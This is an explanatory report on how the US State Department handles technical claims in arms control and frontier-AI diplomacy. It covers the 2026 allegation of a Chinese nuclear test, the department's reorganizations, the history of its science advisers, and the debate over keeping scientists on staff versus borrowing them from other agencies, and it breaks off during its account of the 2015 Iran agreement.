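# Technical expertise in State Department arms control and technology diplomacy

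## Which diplomats handle technical claims, and what they have to judge

Much of the State Department's diplomacy is technical. Its officials negotiate limits on nuclear weapons, judge whether other governments are complying with the ban on biological weapons, and have recently warned about hostile uses of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the government's scientists work outside the department, so officials who present a technical claim abroad rely on other people's measurements and tests. Specialists disagree about whether the department should hire its own scientists, borrow them, or give more authority to the experts it already has. On frontier AI, officials depend on the companies that build the models and on the defense agencies. Whether a diplomat can judge a claim about AI risk without taking their word for it depends first on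 who in the department handles such claims and what judging one involves.

Arms control means agreeing with other states to limit or ban particular weapons. Nonproliferation is the effort to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from spreading. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) describes both as tools of US national security strategy, though critics think they do little to restrain adversaries and restrain US forces too much. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. A compliance finding is the US government's formal judgement on that question, issued through the State Department.

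Congress requires a report on compliance every year. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" for conduct that the government has determined to be contrary to a legally binding obligation. It uses "non-adherence" when the commitment was only political, such as a voluntary halt to nuclear testing, and "concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain and the government has made no determination. North Korea, for example, was in violation of its obligations to accept international nuclear safeguards in 2024. The evidence on Burma did not support a finding of violation, though American worries about its past nuclear work remained. A diplomat who publicly calls a concern a violation overstates the evidence, even if the underlying science is good.

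State leads this work and writes the judgement, contributing policy advice and legal expertise. Most of its evidence comes from the intelligence agencies and from exchanges with other countries. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees those agencies, must concur in the annual report, and State also consults the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

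### From a seismic station to a speech in Geneva

In February 2026 American diplomats accused China of a secret nuclear test, and the case shows the route a technical claim takes. A seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan recorded a small tremor on 22 June 2020, according to a briefing by VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. The station belongs to the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network created under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it is not yet in force. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control and nonproliferation, said the tremor had a magnitude of 2.75 and began about 450 miles from the station, at Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site (OPB, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

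Someone then had to identify the tremor's cause. An explosion pushes rock outward and tends to produce strong compressional waves. An earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, usually produces relatively more shear (side-to-side) motion. WTOP reported that Yeaw called this a "probable explosion" based on comparison with historic explosions and earthquakes, and said the signal was not typical of mining. Liang (2026) gives a detailed account of the affair in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* but names no American agency for this step. The department's own description of compliance work suggests that the evidence would have come from the intelligence agencies.

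The government then had to decide what to release, since a diplomat can show a doubtful counterpart only what has been declassified. A former senior official told CNN that the government had declassified information about the 2020 test, and Yeaw presented further details as newly declassified, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, gave the speech on 6 February at the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral negotiating forum in Geneva. He said that China had tested a nuclear device and tried to hide the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The American delegation put his remarks on the official record through the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February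 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). Yeaw gave the magnitude on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and spoke in Geneva on 23 February. Their stated confidence varied. DiNanno presented the test as a fact, while Yeaw saw "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion at Hudson and called an explosion probable in Geneva.

Beijing called the charge groundless. Liang recounts that Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty's organization, said its network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below about 500 tons of TNT, the level at which the network can reliably detect a test, so its data alone could not determine the cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a signal and could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. After that, any American diplomat defending the charge had to answer seismologists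 as well as the Chinese ambassador.

### The offices in late 2026

The Kennedy administration set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961 as a separate agency for arms control. The Clinton administration merged it into the State Department in 1999, which created DiNanno's post. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) describes three later reorganizations. The Bush administration merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005 but kept verification separate. The Obama administration combined some of the merged bureau's offices with verification in 2010, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio reunited the two groups of offices in 2025.

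The department calls the under secretary "T" and the bureaus and offices under that post the "T family." DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told senators in March that the family had grown from three bureaus to five. The Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN) and the Bureau of Emerging Threats deal most directly with technical claims. The others handle counterterrorism, drugs and law enforcement, and arms sales and military aid. The family's combined annual budget is $9.1 billion, but almost $9 billion of that is foreign assistance, so the total doesn't show how much analysis its staff can do.

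| Office | Standing in late 2026 | Reports to | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN) | Exists, as a 2025 merger of two bureaus | Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security | Christopher Yeaw (as of June 2026) |
| Bureau of Emerging Threats | Exists; formal launch in March 2026 | Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security | Anny Vu (as of March 2026) |
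| Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy | Exists under its old name, much smaller | Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy and Environment | Adam Cassady, new ambassador with an unclear remit |
| Office of the Science and Technology Adviser | Gone as a separate office under the 2025 plan; functions assigned to the cyber bureau | None | None |
| Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) | Exists | Secretary of State | Michael Vance, nominee (as of June 2026) |

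ACN handles the older issues of nuclear arms control, the bans on chemical and biological weapons, export controls and civil nuclear cooperation. It absorbed the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, which led the compliance work described above. Rubio's first plan included "Stability" in the new bureau's name, but the final version dropped it. Yeaw still led the bureau in June, when *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) previewed his testimony to a House subcommittee.

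Much of ACN's technical work happens outside public speeches. DiNanno counted more than 100 demarches, or formal diplomatic messages, asking other governments to stop shipments that could help build illicit missiles. Each one rests on a claim that the goods are suited to that purpose. ACN is also trying to build an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The idea is President Trump's, and DiNanno wants the system working "in the very near term". A biological weapons expert may therefore have to judge a claim about what AI can do.

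Claims about frontier AI fall mainly to the Bureau of Emerging Threats. Rubio announced the bureau in April 2025, but the department did not formally notify Congress until March 2026. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* lists its five offices as Cybersecurity, Critical Infrastructure Security, Disruptive Technology, Space Security and Threat Assessment. DiNanno described its remit as "unbounded in terms of domain", from undersea cables to outer space, including malicious uses of AI and quantum computing. The bureau has some experience of verification because it worked on an inspection of China's Zhongshan station in Antarctica to check compliance with the Antarctic Treaty.

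The bureau leads the department's response to national security threats involving AI. In his testimony, DiNanno gave the examples of promoting American AI security as an international standard and penalizing adversaries who misuse AI systems. Both tasks require someone to first determine what a given system can do or has done, but he did not assign that job to anyone.

Anny Vu, the career diplomat who leads the Bureau of Emerging Threats, was recently chargé d'affaires to China. According to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, the department had not disclosed the bureau's budget, its staffing level or how it would divide work with agencies that already have cyber expertise. David Small, a board member at the security firm Xcape, told the magazine that having three veteran diplomats in charge suggested a focus on sanctions and treaty-writing more than technical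 repair. He also advised companies to use the Office of Disruptive Technology as their main channel for telling the government which AI rules are feasible, which would mean that some of the office's knowledge of AI came from the industry.

In 2025 GAO, the congressional audit office, described the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy as leading the department's foreign policy on cyberspace and digital technologies. The reorganization then broke the bureau up. Its international security division went to Emerging Threats, and what remained was to concentrate on technical standards and internet governance, OODA Loop reported. In August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Adam Cassady as ambassador for cyber and digital policy, a post that had been vacant since the start of Trump's second term. According to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau*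 (2026), it is not entirely clear how many of the bureau's former responsibilities he will have.

The State Department dropped the Office of the Science and Technology Adviser to the Secretary from its organization chart in April 2025, according to FedScoop's *State Department reorganization impacts science, cyber bureaus*. A notice to Congress assigned the cyber bureau the functions of that office and of the Biden administration's special envoy for critical and emerging technology, who had covered AI. Layoffs that July removed some of the people who were supposed to take over the work, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, had expected Emerging Threats to build on the envoy's work. A foreign official who wants to talk to the State Department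 about an AI model can now approach at least two offices.

INR is the department's own intelligence service, small and known for dissenting from larger agencies. Its expertise is more in countries than in technologies. In *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency*, Abramson (2026) writes that the typical analyst has languages and years of area study, and contrasts INR with agencies that specialize in technical capabilities. Abramson spent 20 years there and left in anger over the 2025 cuts, but the description of the staff does not depend on that grievance. Michael Vance, the nominee to run INR, conceded part of this in written answers in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Department of State Intelligence and Research Mission and Resources* (2026). He said that much of the most current knowledge of emerging technologies is outside government, and that analysts need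 conferences, war games and cleared discussions to reach it. The committee backed Vance by 9 votes to 8, according to its *Results of Committee Executive Business Meeting* (2026).

### Where the other technical staff sit

The Department of Energy's national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, have the deepest nuclear knowledge. According to Liang, two experts at one of them, Lawrence Livermore, wrote in 2020 that recordings of past tests at a known site might let the international network detect new underground explosions there down to a few tons of TNT or less. This matters for the Chinese case because Floyd's figure of 500 tons is easy to mistake for a detection limit that applies everywhere.

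The Pentagon has its own detection specialists in the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs American sensors for spotting nuclear explosions. It also has review groups that monitor the military's treaty compliance. The intelligence agencies collect and interpret most of what State uses, and the larger ones, such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, can put several analysts on a subject where INR has one.

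The government's civilian testing body for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce is not among the officials State consults on the annual compliance report. There has been little reason to add the Secretary, since the report covers no agreement on frontier AI, but as a result diplomats with an AI question lack the settled list of people to consult that diplomats with a nuclear question have.

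### Three abilities inside the word "expertise"

People who say the department lacks expertise may mean any of several things. The AI sentences below are invented, and the nuclear ones paraphrase the Chinese case or follow from it.

Producing an analysis means turning raw data into a conclusion. A seismologist writes, "The event had a magnitude of 2.75, and its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion." An evaluator, a body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, writes, "With its safeguards off, the model broke into the test network in nine runs out of ten." Reaching either conclusion requires instruments or access to the model, as well as colleagues who do such work every week.

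Officials need much less to find the weak point in someone else's analysis than to produce their own. They need to know what seismologists and AI evaluators usually assume, and be willing to do some arithmetic. NORSAR, for example, cautioned that earthquakes can also look like the Chinese signal when there is only one good station. An official could similarly ask how an AI model tested against an undefended network would do against a defended one. Arithmetic helps with claims about decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a cavity to weaken its seismic signal. According to a 2012 National Academies study that Liang cites, a cavity in salt has cut the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 70, but in rock the factor would be only 20 to 40. China tested in granite and other rock, where a decoupled 300-ton explosion would look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons. An official who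 can do that division can ask whether the recorded signal fits the yield that a colleague is about to allege.

Knowing whom to ask depends mostly on knowing people in the field. A diplomat who cannot read a seismogram can still give useful advice, such as "Call NORSAR, which has its own recording and had no part in our assessment" or "Ask CAISI whether it ran that test itself or is repeating the company's figures." This requires knowing who holds independent evidence and who has a stake in the answer. The Chinese case showed that such knowledge is not always enough. An official who called all the right people in February 2026 would have heard near-certainty from Yeaw, a refusal to judge from NORSAR, and from Floyd that the network's data could not settle the question. To choose among those answers, the official would have had to find the weak points in each. There are fewer people to call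 about a frontier model, and they usually include the company that built it.

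## The view that the department needs scientists of its own

Outside experts can help only if an official has already noticed that something may be wrong. Technical statements often reach diplomats in draft speeches, talking points and other people's summaries, and a diplomat who sees nothing odd in them has no reason to call a national laboratory. People who want the State Department to employ its own scientists therefore favor career specialists, meaning permanent civil servants or Foreign Service officers with technical training in the subjects they handle.

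Supporters of this view also distrust the outside experts the department would otherwise consult. In *The Pervasive Role of Science, Technology, and Health in Foreign Policy* (1999), the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote that the department must be able to "reach its own conclusions, particularly when conflicting technical views are expressed by vested interests". The council's *Diplomacy for the 21st Century* (2015) makes a similar point about meetings within the government. It says that other agencies bring deep technical knowledge, so State's team should include specialists who can follow the technical argument as well as policy experts.

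The rest of the case is that experts on staff remember past negotiations. Wulf, Rust and Ward (2008), in *Securing the Nonproliferation Capability of the Department of State*, credited nearly three decades of American leadership in the field partly to the "strong cadre of civil service experts" at ACDA, the former arms control agency. Edward Ifft, a physicist who commented on their drafts, is the sort of expert they wanted to keep. He took part in the test-ban treaty negotiations and in the SALT and START negotiations on Soviet and American long-range nuclear weapons. Someone with that record can recall why a proposal failed last time. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) extends the argument from individuals to organizations. The losses it lists include an agency and "pre-negotiation capacity, trained personnel, organizational routines, and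 professional relationships".

### Science at State before 2000

American embassies have had science specialists since 1950, and the first were mostly senior scientists from universities and research centres. In the mid-1980s the department had 22 Science Counselors, who held its senior scientific posts abroad, and almost all had strong technical backgrounds. By 1999 it had ten, and few of them had such backgrounds.

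Science also lost standing in Washington. The department stopped recognizing it as a specialization for Foreign Service officers, and in May 1997 abolished its highest-ranking science post, a deputy assistant secretary. Anne Keatley Solomon, who lost that job, described the decision as triage on "the last remnants of the department's enfeebled science and technology division", according to *Science Savvy in Foreign Affairs* in Issues in Science and Technology. *Science at the State Department*, a reply from inside the department in the same publication, called the idea that science had passed the department by "just plain wrong".

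The department, then under Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, nevertheless asked the Academies for help. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the request came out of concern that the department could not foresee relevant scientific developments or work them into its policy. The Academies' 17-member committee gave an interim report in September 1998 and finished a year later.

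The National Research Council committee found that the department's leaders dealt with scientific questions mainly when a crisis broke out or a contentious meeting was approaching. It thought that the department had strong political and economic analysis but no comparable strength in science, and that two offices each needed at least one senior specialist with a technical background to raise questions. These were INR, the department's intelligence bureau, which had about 130 analysts, and the Policy Planning Staff, which had 16 positions. The committee also recognized, long before frontier AI, that diplomats' dependence on interested companies was a problem. The bureaus for economic affairs and for international organizations already supplemented their staff with experts from industry and other agencies. The committee considered these bureaus fairly well equipped, but said that in some cases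 they needed a wider range of expertise that was not "biased toward special interests".

### The 1999 recommendations and the Adviser

The committee made twelve main recommendations. It called for a minimum of scientific literacy for every Foreign Service officer, more weight on science in the entrance examination, and promotion incentives for people who served well in scientific posts. It also asked for at least 25 Science Counselors with strong scientific education and experience, and about a dozen new positions in Washington.

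The committee also saw limits to what the department should do in-house. It told the department to use more specialists on loan from other agencies and to hand over scientific programmes that it had no compelling reason to run. Its definition of literacy included knowing which American institutions do what, so even under the best-known statement of this view, diplomats would spend a good deal of time consulting outsiders.

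The 1999 committee's most durable proposal was a senior science adviser. Carnegie Corporation (1992) had already published a proposal for a scientist or engineer who would report to the Secretary. The committee wanted someone at the highest civil service rank, with at least three professional staff, who would sit in an under secretary's office but also have a direct line to the Secretary. One of the adviser's duties would be to point out uncertainties that scientists should examine. Congress created the post by law that year but dropped the direct line. The Science and Technology Adviser would report to the Secretary "through the appropriate Under Secretary," and the Secretary would decide the Adviser's rank and powers.

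In May 2000 the department published a response that adopted almost all the recommendations, according to AIP (2000). Albright called the effort "a multiyear, multiadministration, bipartisan mission". Government Executive's *Science & Diplomacy* (2000) reported that science policy experts were cautiously optimistic but had seen earlier reforms fail, and that they expected it to take several years to know whether these would work.

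The first Adviser, Norman Neureiter, was an organic chemist who had worked for Texas Instruments and served as a science officer in Bonn and Warsaw. The next three were a physical chemist, a molecular biologist and a theoretical physicist. They served for two years, with the option of a third, and the post stayed empty for long periods after three of the four left.

In 2015, a National Research Council committee found that the Adviser's office had good people but little influence. The Adviser had seen little of the Secretary, though under secretaries were available when needed. The office had ten positions, including three fellows and a student intern, and no funds of its own except a limited amount for travel. It did not appear on the department's organization chart. The Adviser did not routinely see policy papers with scientific content before they went to senior officials, which is a serious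 flaw if the reason for employing a scientist is to catch bad arguments in time.

The department's inspector general examined the office in early 2021. The resulting report, *Inspection of the Office of the Science and Technology Adviser* (2021), is the best evidence on what happens when in-house scientists stay only briefly. Four Advisers or acting Advisers had led the office in four years, and only two of its nine employees had been there longer than 18 months. The Adviser who left in December 2020 was a dean of engineering on loan from Purdue University, and the terms of the loan barred him from officially supervising career staff. He promoted research agreements on quantum information with foreign governments without consulting the bureau or the White House office in charge of the subject, which complicated their work. An employee of the office discussed AI regulation with European Union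 officials before the US government had agreed on a position. Staff told the inspectors that newcomers often did not know how to clear a policy with other offices, because many were short-term science fellows who had never worked in government.

Colleagues praised Matt Chessen, the acting Adviser who followed the dean. He was a career Foreign Service officer who had studied AI policy at George Washington University, and he ran a weekly meeting on AI and clarified which office was responsible for what. Advocates of career specialists would expect this contrast with the dean, but the evidence is mixed. Officials credited the dean with securing a science agreement with Taiwan in months, when such agreements normally take years. The inspectors complained about coordination and did not report any scientific errors.

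The cyber bureau, the office's planned successor, was also due to absorb AI specialists and PhD scientists from two neighbouring offices. A former official said in Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025) that the 2025 layoffs largely eliminated those offices before this could happen. Merry Walker, a Foreign Service officer who had worked in one of the two offices, told FedScoop that she understood the case for a reorganization because some of the scientific offices duplicated each other, but that carrying out a White House policy on AI still required staff.

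### Embassies and the 2015 study

The department had also asked for the 2015 study. That committee made 27 recommendations and singled out nine for early attention, and the nine are a mixed collection. They asked the Secretary to keep giving leadership on science, policy documents to draw on the whole of society, and the department to find out who was following its roughly 1,000 social media accounts. They wanted decisions on funding scientific cooperation to give more weight to its effect on civil society. The remaining five were closer to the question of expertise:

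- regular assessments of coming scientific developments, led by the Adviser;
- an advisory board of independent scientists;
- a status for the Adviser equal to that of an assistant secretary;
- well-qualified science counselors at the embassies where science mattered most;
- more working time for training.

None of the nine simply called for hiring more scientists. The committee expected most of the counselors to be Foreign Service officers with long experience of scientific issues, and the board would have consisted of outsiders. Its remit was "non-defense issues", and the suggested topics ranged from solar energy to synthetic biology but did not include AI. The Academies reviewed nuclear monitoring and verification separately and issued an interim report in 2021.

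The committee's best-known finding was a "tale of two States". The department had hired technically skilled civil servants and brought in fellows in Washington, while its embassies had fallen behind. The number of embassy officers responsible for environment, science, technology and health rose from 143 in 1999 to 223 in 2014. But fewer than half of them did the work full-time, some spent less than a tenth of their time on it, and relatively few had studied or worked in science in any depth.

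At the committee's request, the department sent the officers a questionnaire, and those at more than 50 embassies replied. Over 80 percent said more intensive training would have made them more effective, and only half thought they had been adequately informed when they arrived. Nearly a third said their post was neglecting important issues. A decade later *A Practitioner's Framework*, published by AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, drew on work in the Adviser's office and reported that most embassies still lacked consistent tools, training or staff for science.

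Some of the obstacles were administrative and could be fixed. The federal personnel office did not accept a science or engineering degree as sufficient education for jobs classified as "Foreign Affairs", so a State Department office that wanted to keep a physicist after a fellowship might be unable to offer them a vacant post. The committee recommended asking for a change in the standard. Personnel officials also said that the department could give scientifically skilled applicants extra points in Foreign Service selection, as it did for Arabic speakers, if its leaders chose to.

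| Recommendation | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A science adviser to the Secretary | 1999 | Appointed from 2000; no separate office since the 2025 reorganization |
| At least 25 Science Counselors | 1999 | Number fell from 10 in 1999 to 6 in 2015 |
| "Scientific Affairs" in an under secretary's title | 1999 | Absent in 2015 from the title of the under secretary over the main science offices |
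| More specialists on loan from other agencies | 1999 | Partly carried out by 2015, with embassy visits of up to 90 days and longer loans in Washington |
| More scientific positions in Washington | 1999 | Several bureaus hired technical civil servants; the 2025 layoffs reversed part of this |
| An outside board of science advisers | 1999 | The 2015 committee recommended one again |
| Assistant-secretary status for the Adviser | 2015 | Overtaken by the loss of the office |

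The longest-lasting steps, the Adviser's office and the technical hires, were in Washington, and a Secretary with other priorities could still reverse them. A law protected the Adviser's post but set no minimum for its staff or budget.

### Career specialists in arms control

The arms control version of the argument came more from former officials than from scientific academies. Norman Wulf handled nonproliferation at ACDA for 14 years and then represented the president on the subject. In May 2008 he submitted the paper he had written with Dean Rust and Barclay Ward to a Senate subcommittee, on behalf of a volunteer group made up largely of retired officials.

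Wulf and colleagues described a slow loss of civil servants, which they attributed partly to reduced chances of promotion. Under ACDA, a specialist could hope to rise to office director. After the 1999 merger, the department cut the number of senior executive posts open to civil servants in the relevant bureaus, and several office directorships went to Foreign Service officers. Wulf and colleagues thought these officers had much to offer, but that most leadership posts required a high level of expertise, which the Foreign Service gave them little incentive to acquire. With fewer senior posts open to them, scientists who had offers from outside the government had less reason to stay.

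They proposed rehiring people who had left, recruiting a new generation that included physical scientists, and opening a path to the senior ranks. They also suggested using retirees, and special hiring authority if the ordinary rules got in the way. They added that a semi-autonomous agency within State would attract scientists more easily because it would have a clear identity and mission.

Yet they also wanted to shrink the verification and compliance bureau, one of the more technical parts of the department. They argued that the bureau had far more resources than its legal duties required, that an office of 10 to 15 people could perform those duties, and that the staff released should go to nonproliferation and arms control diplomacy. People who agreed that State needed career experts could still disagree sharply about where. The group's members endorsed the paper's general thrust, but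 not necessarily each proposal.

The department kept some technical expertise. In 2015 the National Research Council committee counted more than 100 technically oriented staff with scientific or engineering degrees in the department's defense-related bureaus, many with decades of experience. But many had come from ACDA and were becoming eligible to retire.

Laura Kennedy, a retired ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, was concerned about a different gap in *Getting State Back into Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, written shortly before the Biden administration took office. She thought that the civil service still had outstanding experts but that the Foreign Service had lost its nuclear specialists. The Foreign Service career ladder was "virtually nonexistent" in the bureau then responsible for arms control and verification, and it had lost many of its rungs in the nonproliferation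 bureau. When the department needed someone in 2011 to lead the American side of the commission implementing New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range weapons, it called John Ordway out of retirement for his diplomatic skill and his knowledge of Russia.

Ordway's career is better evidence that the department needs institutional memory than that it needs scientists. Kennedy valued him and the other diplomats she named mostly for their language skills, regional knowledge and negotiating ability, combined with a grasp of weapons issues. She proposed pairing posts at the arms control missions in Vienna and Geneva with jobs in the matching Washington offices, so that officers would arrive knowing the subject. She also wanted a group of Asia experts trained in arms control, like the Russia specialists of the Cold War. Although she defended career expertise in the nuclear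 field, she urged the department to look outside the government for expertise on AI, cyber and space.

### Thin data and interested witnesses

The 2015 committee relied on its members' experience, presentations by officials, information it requested from organizations, other bodies' reports and the embassy questionnaire. It acknowledged that several of its topics had no well-developed data "or even significant reports", and said it had cross-checked the anecdotes as well as it could. The department did not know how many of its officials had a high level of scientific expertise, so the committee estimated the number at "several hundred civil servants". The department also didn't routinely record what its embassies achieved in science.

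That evidence shows that posts disappeared and that officers felt unprepared, but not how often a specialist on the staff prevented a mistake. None of the listed sources compares negotiations or public accusations handled with technical staff involved to those handled without them. Such a comparison would be hard to make, because an error caught in a draft leaves no public record. The central claim, that insiders notice bad arguments in time, is therefore plausible but mostly unmeasured.

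The Academies also had something to gain. A scientific academy is naturally inclined to recommend scientists, and this one had close ties to the department. E. William Colglazier, the Adviser from 2011 to 2014, had been chief operating officer of the National Research Council, whose committee later recommended raising the Adviser's rank. The committee praised the practice of letting leading scientific organizations nominate candidates for the post, and suggested that the Adviser's office hire "appropriate U.S. organizations" to help it develop initiatives. The National Academy of Sciences held the contract for the Jefferson fellowships, which bring professors into the department for a year. The State Department OIG put the combined value of that contract and one with another scientific association at more than $7 million.

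These are reasons to discount the studies somewhat, but not heavily. Anyone can check the fall in the number of Science Counselors, and the 1999 committee's advice to hand programmes to other agencies would have reduced the department's own scientific role. The 2015 committee included people from development and foreign policy as well as science. Wulf's group did have its own loyalties, since many of its members had worked at ACDA and missed it. The 2021 inspectors had the least to gain. They found that short-term experts who did not know the department caused trouble that a career officer was able to reduce, which supports the case for permanent staff more than the case for people with doctorates.

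Knowledge of how AI models behave goes out of date much faster than knowledge of how shock waves travel through granite, so an AI specialist hired for life has to keep relearning the subject. The 2015 committee recognized this problem in general terms. It wanted a permanent cadre, but it liked the Adviser's short term because each newcomer brought current knowledge, and it relied on training to keep everyone else up to date. Employees then spent 5 to 7 percent of their time on training, or about 13 to 18 days in a 260-day working year. The committee's target was 15 percent, or 39 days. Training time also has to cover intensive language courses and assignments to war colleges.

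## The view that diplomats should borrow expertise

Diplomats borrow expertise when they get technical judgement from people who work for another agency, a company or an outside body. The main argument for this is that scientists who stay at a laboratory keep up with their subject through ordinary work, without training leave. To answer every technical question itself, a foreign ministry would need seismologists, centrifuge engineers, virologists and machine learning researchers. Most would have little to do in most weeks, and all would have left the instruments, data and colleagues that made their advice useful.

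The physicist Ernest Moniz was energy secretary, and so led a department that lends expertise to diplomats, when he wrote *Science-Based Nuclear Security and the Iran Agreement* (2015). He argued that the knowledge diplomats use comes out of large programmes that exist for other reasons. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon underground for almost 23 years, so the Energy Department's laboratories had learned to simulate weapons by computer, improving their simulations about a hundredfold each decade. They also developed instruments to measure enrichment while Russia diluted weapons uranium for sale to American power plants, under a deal that began in 1993. Moniz expected similar technology to help verify the Iran agreement, a need the State Department could not have budgeted for in 1993.

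The department has also struggled to fill scientific jobs, even when it had the money. Staff in its three arms control bureaus complained more about structure than resources, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004). Yet when the Inspector General looked at the verification bureau that year, six of the twelve posts in its technology office were vacant, including those for specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Managers blamed slow approval of job descriptions and a lack of qualified candidates. An analyst on loan from INR filled some of the gap.

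### How a loan works

The simplest way to borrow expertise is to bring in a detailee, someone who moves to the State Department for a time and then returns to their home institution. In 2004 the verification bureau had 62 people in permanent posts and about a dozen detailees and fellows, some from the Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories and some from the military services. Borrowing staff could involve delays. One fellow who arrived to advise on export controls was of little use for several months because his security clearance was too low.

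Other experts stay in their own agencies and meet State officials in interagency groups. Congress encouraged this in 1989 in the U.S. Code's *Arms control verification* provision, which urged the president to form a working group on verification methods. By 2004 the verification bureau's technology office was taking part in more than 30 intelligence groups that monitored weapons and disarmament, and it co-chaired another that coordinated research on verification technology. Borrowing expertise through committees also takes staff, and with half its posts empty, the office was struggling to keep up.

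Libya's disarmament shows how State can lead a disarmament effort without supplying most of the experts. After Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its unconventional weapons and longer-range missiles, the verification bureau assembled a team of more than 50 people from a dozen agencies. State officials led the chemical, biological and missile missions, and one of the bureau's offices planned the deployment of American weapons experts. Inspectors who reviewed the work praised it but noted a conflict of interest, because the same officials would later have to report on whether their own verification had been good enough.

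Technical staff from other agencies also join delegations and sometimes negotiate. Charles McWilliam, a mechanical engineer, had worked at the Nevada Test Site since 1974. He became chief negotiator there during the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 and 1989, when American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles McWilliam* (2005).

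### What the law allows

The Secretary of State's power to borrow expertise dates from the 1961 act that created ACDA and is now in section 2581 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The neighbouring section 2579 only required an annual report on arms control studies, and it lapsed in 2000.

Under section 2581, the Secretary may use another agency's staff, equipment or facilities for arms control work, but only with that agency's consent. The Secretary may also appoint people with "specialized technical expertise" outside the normal civil service rules on hiring and pay. Their pay may not exceed the top of grade 15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal scale, and they may fill no more than 10 percent of the department's arms control posts. The three bureaus had about 352 employees in 2004, so if every job counted, the limit would have been about 35 people. Consultants may normally work up to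 130 days a year. Detailees keep their standing and promotion prospects at their home agencies, which matters to scientists who fear falling behind their colleagues.

The department has used the hiring power a good deal, though not always as Congress intended. The inspectors found in 2004 that the arms control and verification bureaus had used it "extensively", including to recruit scientists. The bureaus had apparently also used it to hire generalists, including someone for a public affairs job. The inspectors gave no total, but warned that misuse could leave no room for specialists in an emergency and asked for a review of both bureaus' appointments.

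Yleem Poblete, who ran the verification bureau in the first Trump administration, asked Congress in *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe* (2025) for more flexibility to bring in technical talent from other agencies and, where practicable, from the private sector. She also wanted better promotion prospects for the scientists already in the bureau. The law already permits staff loans and special appointments, so the obstacle is more likely to be consent, clearances or pay than a lack of legal authority. The pay ceiling is a particular problem with AI specialists, whom companies can pay far more. The law also covers only arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament work, so a specialist in general AI policy might not qualify.

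Contractors also may not decide policy. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation* called for a study to ensure that only federal employees did this and other "inherently governmental" work. For example, a contractor can calculate how much plutonium a reactor would produce, but a federal employee has to decide whether that amount is acceptable.

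### The 2015 Iran agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) is the best case for borrowing expertise. Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a first nuclear weapon. Moniz (2015), in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Armed Services*, estimated this at two to three months without the agreement and, for at least ten years, at least a year with it.

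In simplified form, breakout time is the remaining enrichment work divided by the work that all the centrifuges can do in a month. Fewer or older centrifuges lengthen it. A smaller stock of partly enriched uranium also lengthens it, because Iran would have more enrichment left to do. A concession on one number therefore changed what the others had to be, and negotiators needed new calculations as proposals changed.

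Kevin Veal handled many of these requests. He was a senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. He attended every negotiating session and sent questions back to the laboratories. Some answers came within hours, according to NDTV's *In Atomic Labs Across US, a Race To Stop Iran* (2015), a reprint of a New York Times article. Moniz joined the talks in February 2015 as lead American negotiator on the nuclear terms. Jon Finer, then chief of staff to Secretary of State John Kerry, recalled in Michigan Public's *What's it like to negotiate with Iran?* (2026) that the Americans had expert advisers "just outside the room".

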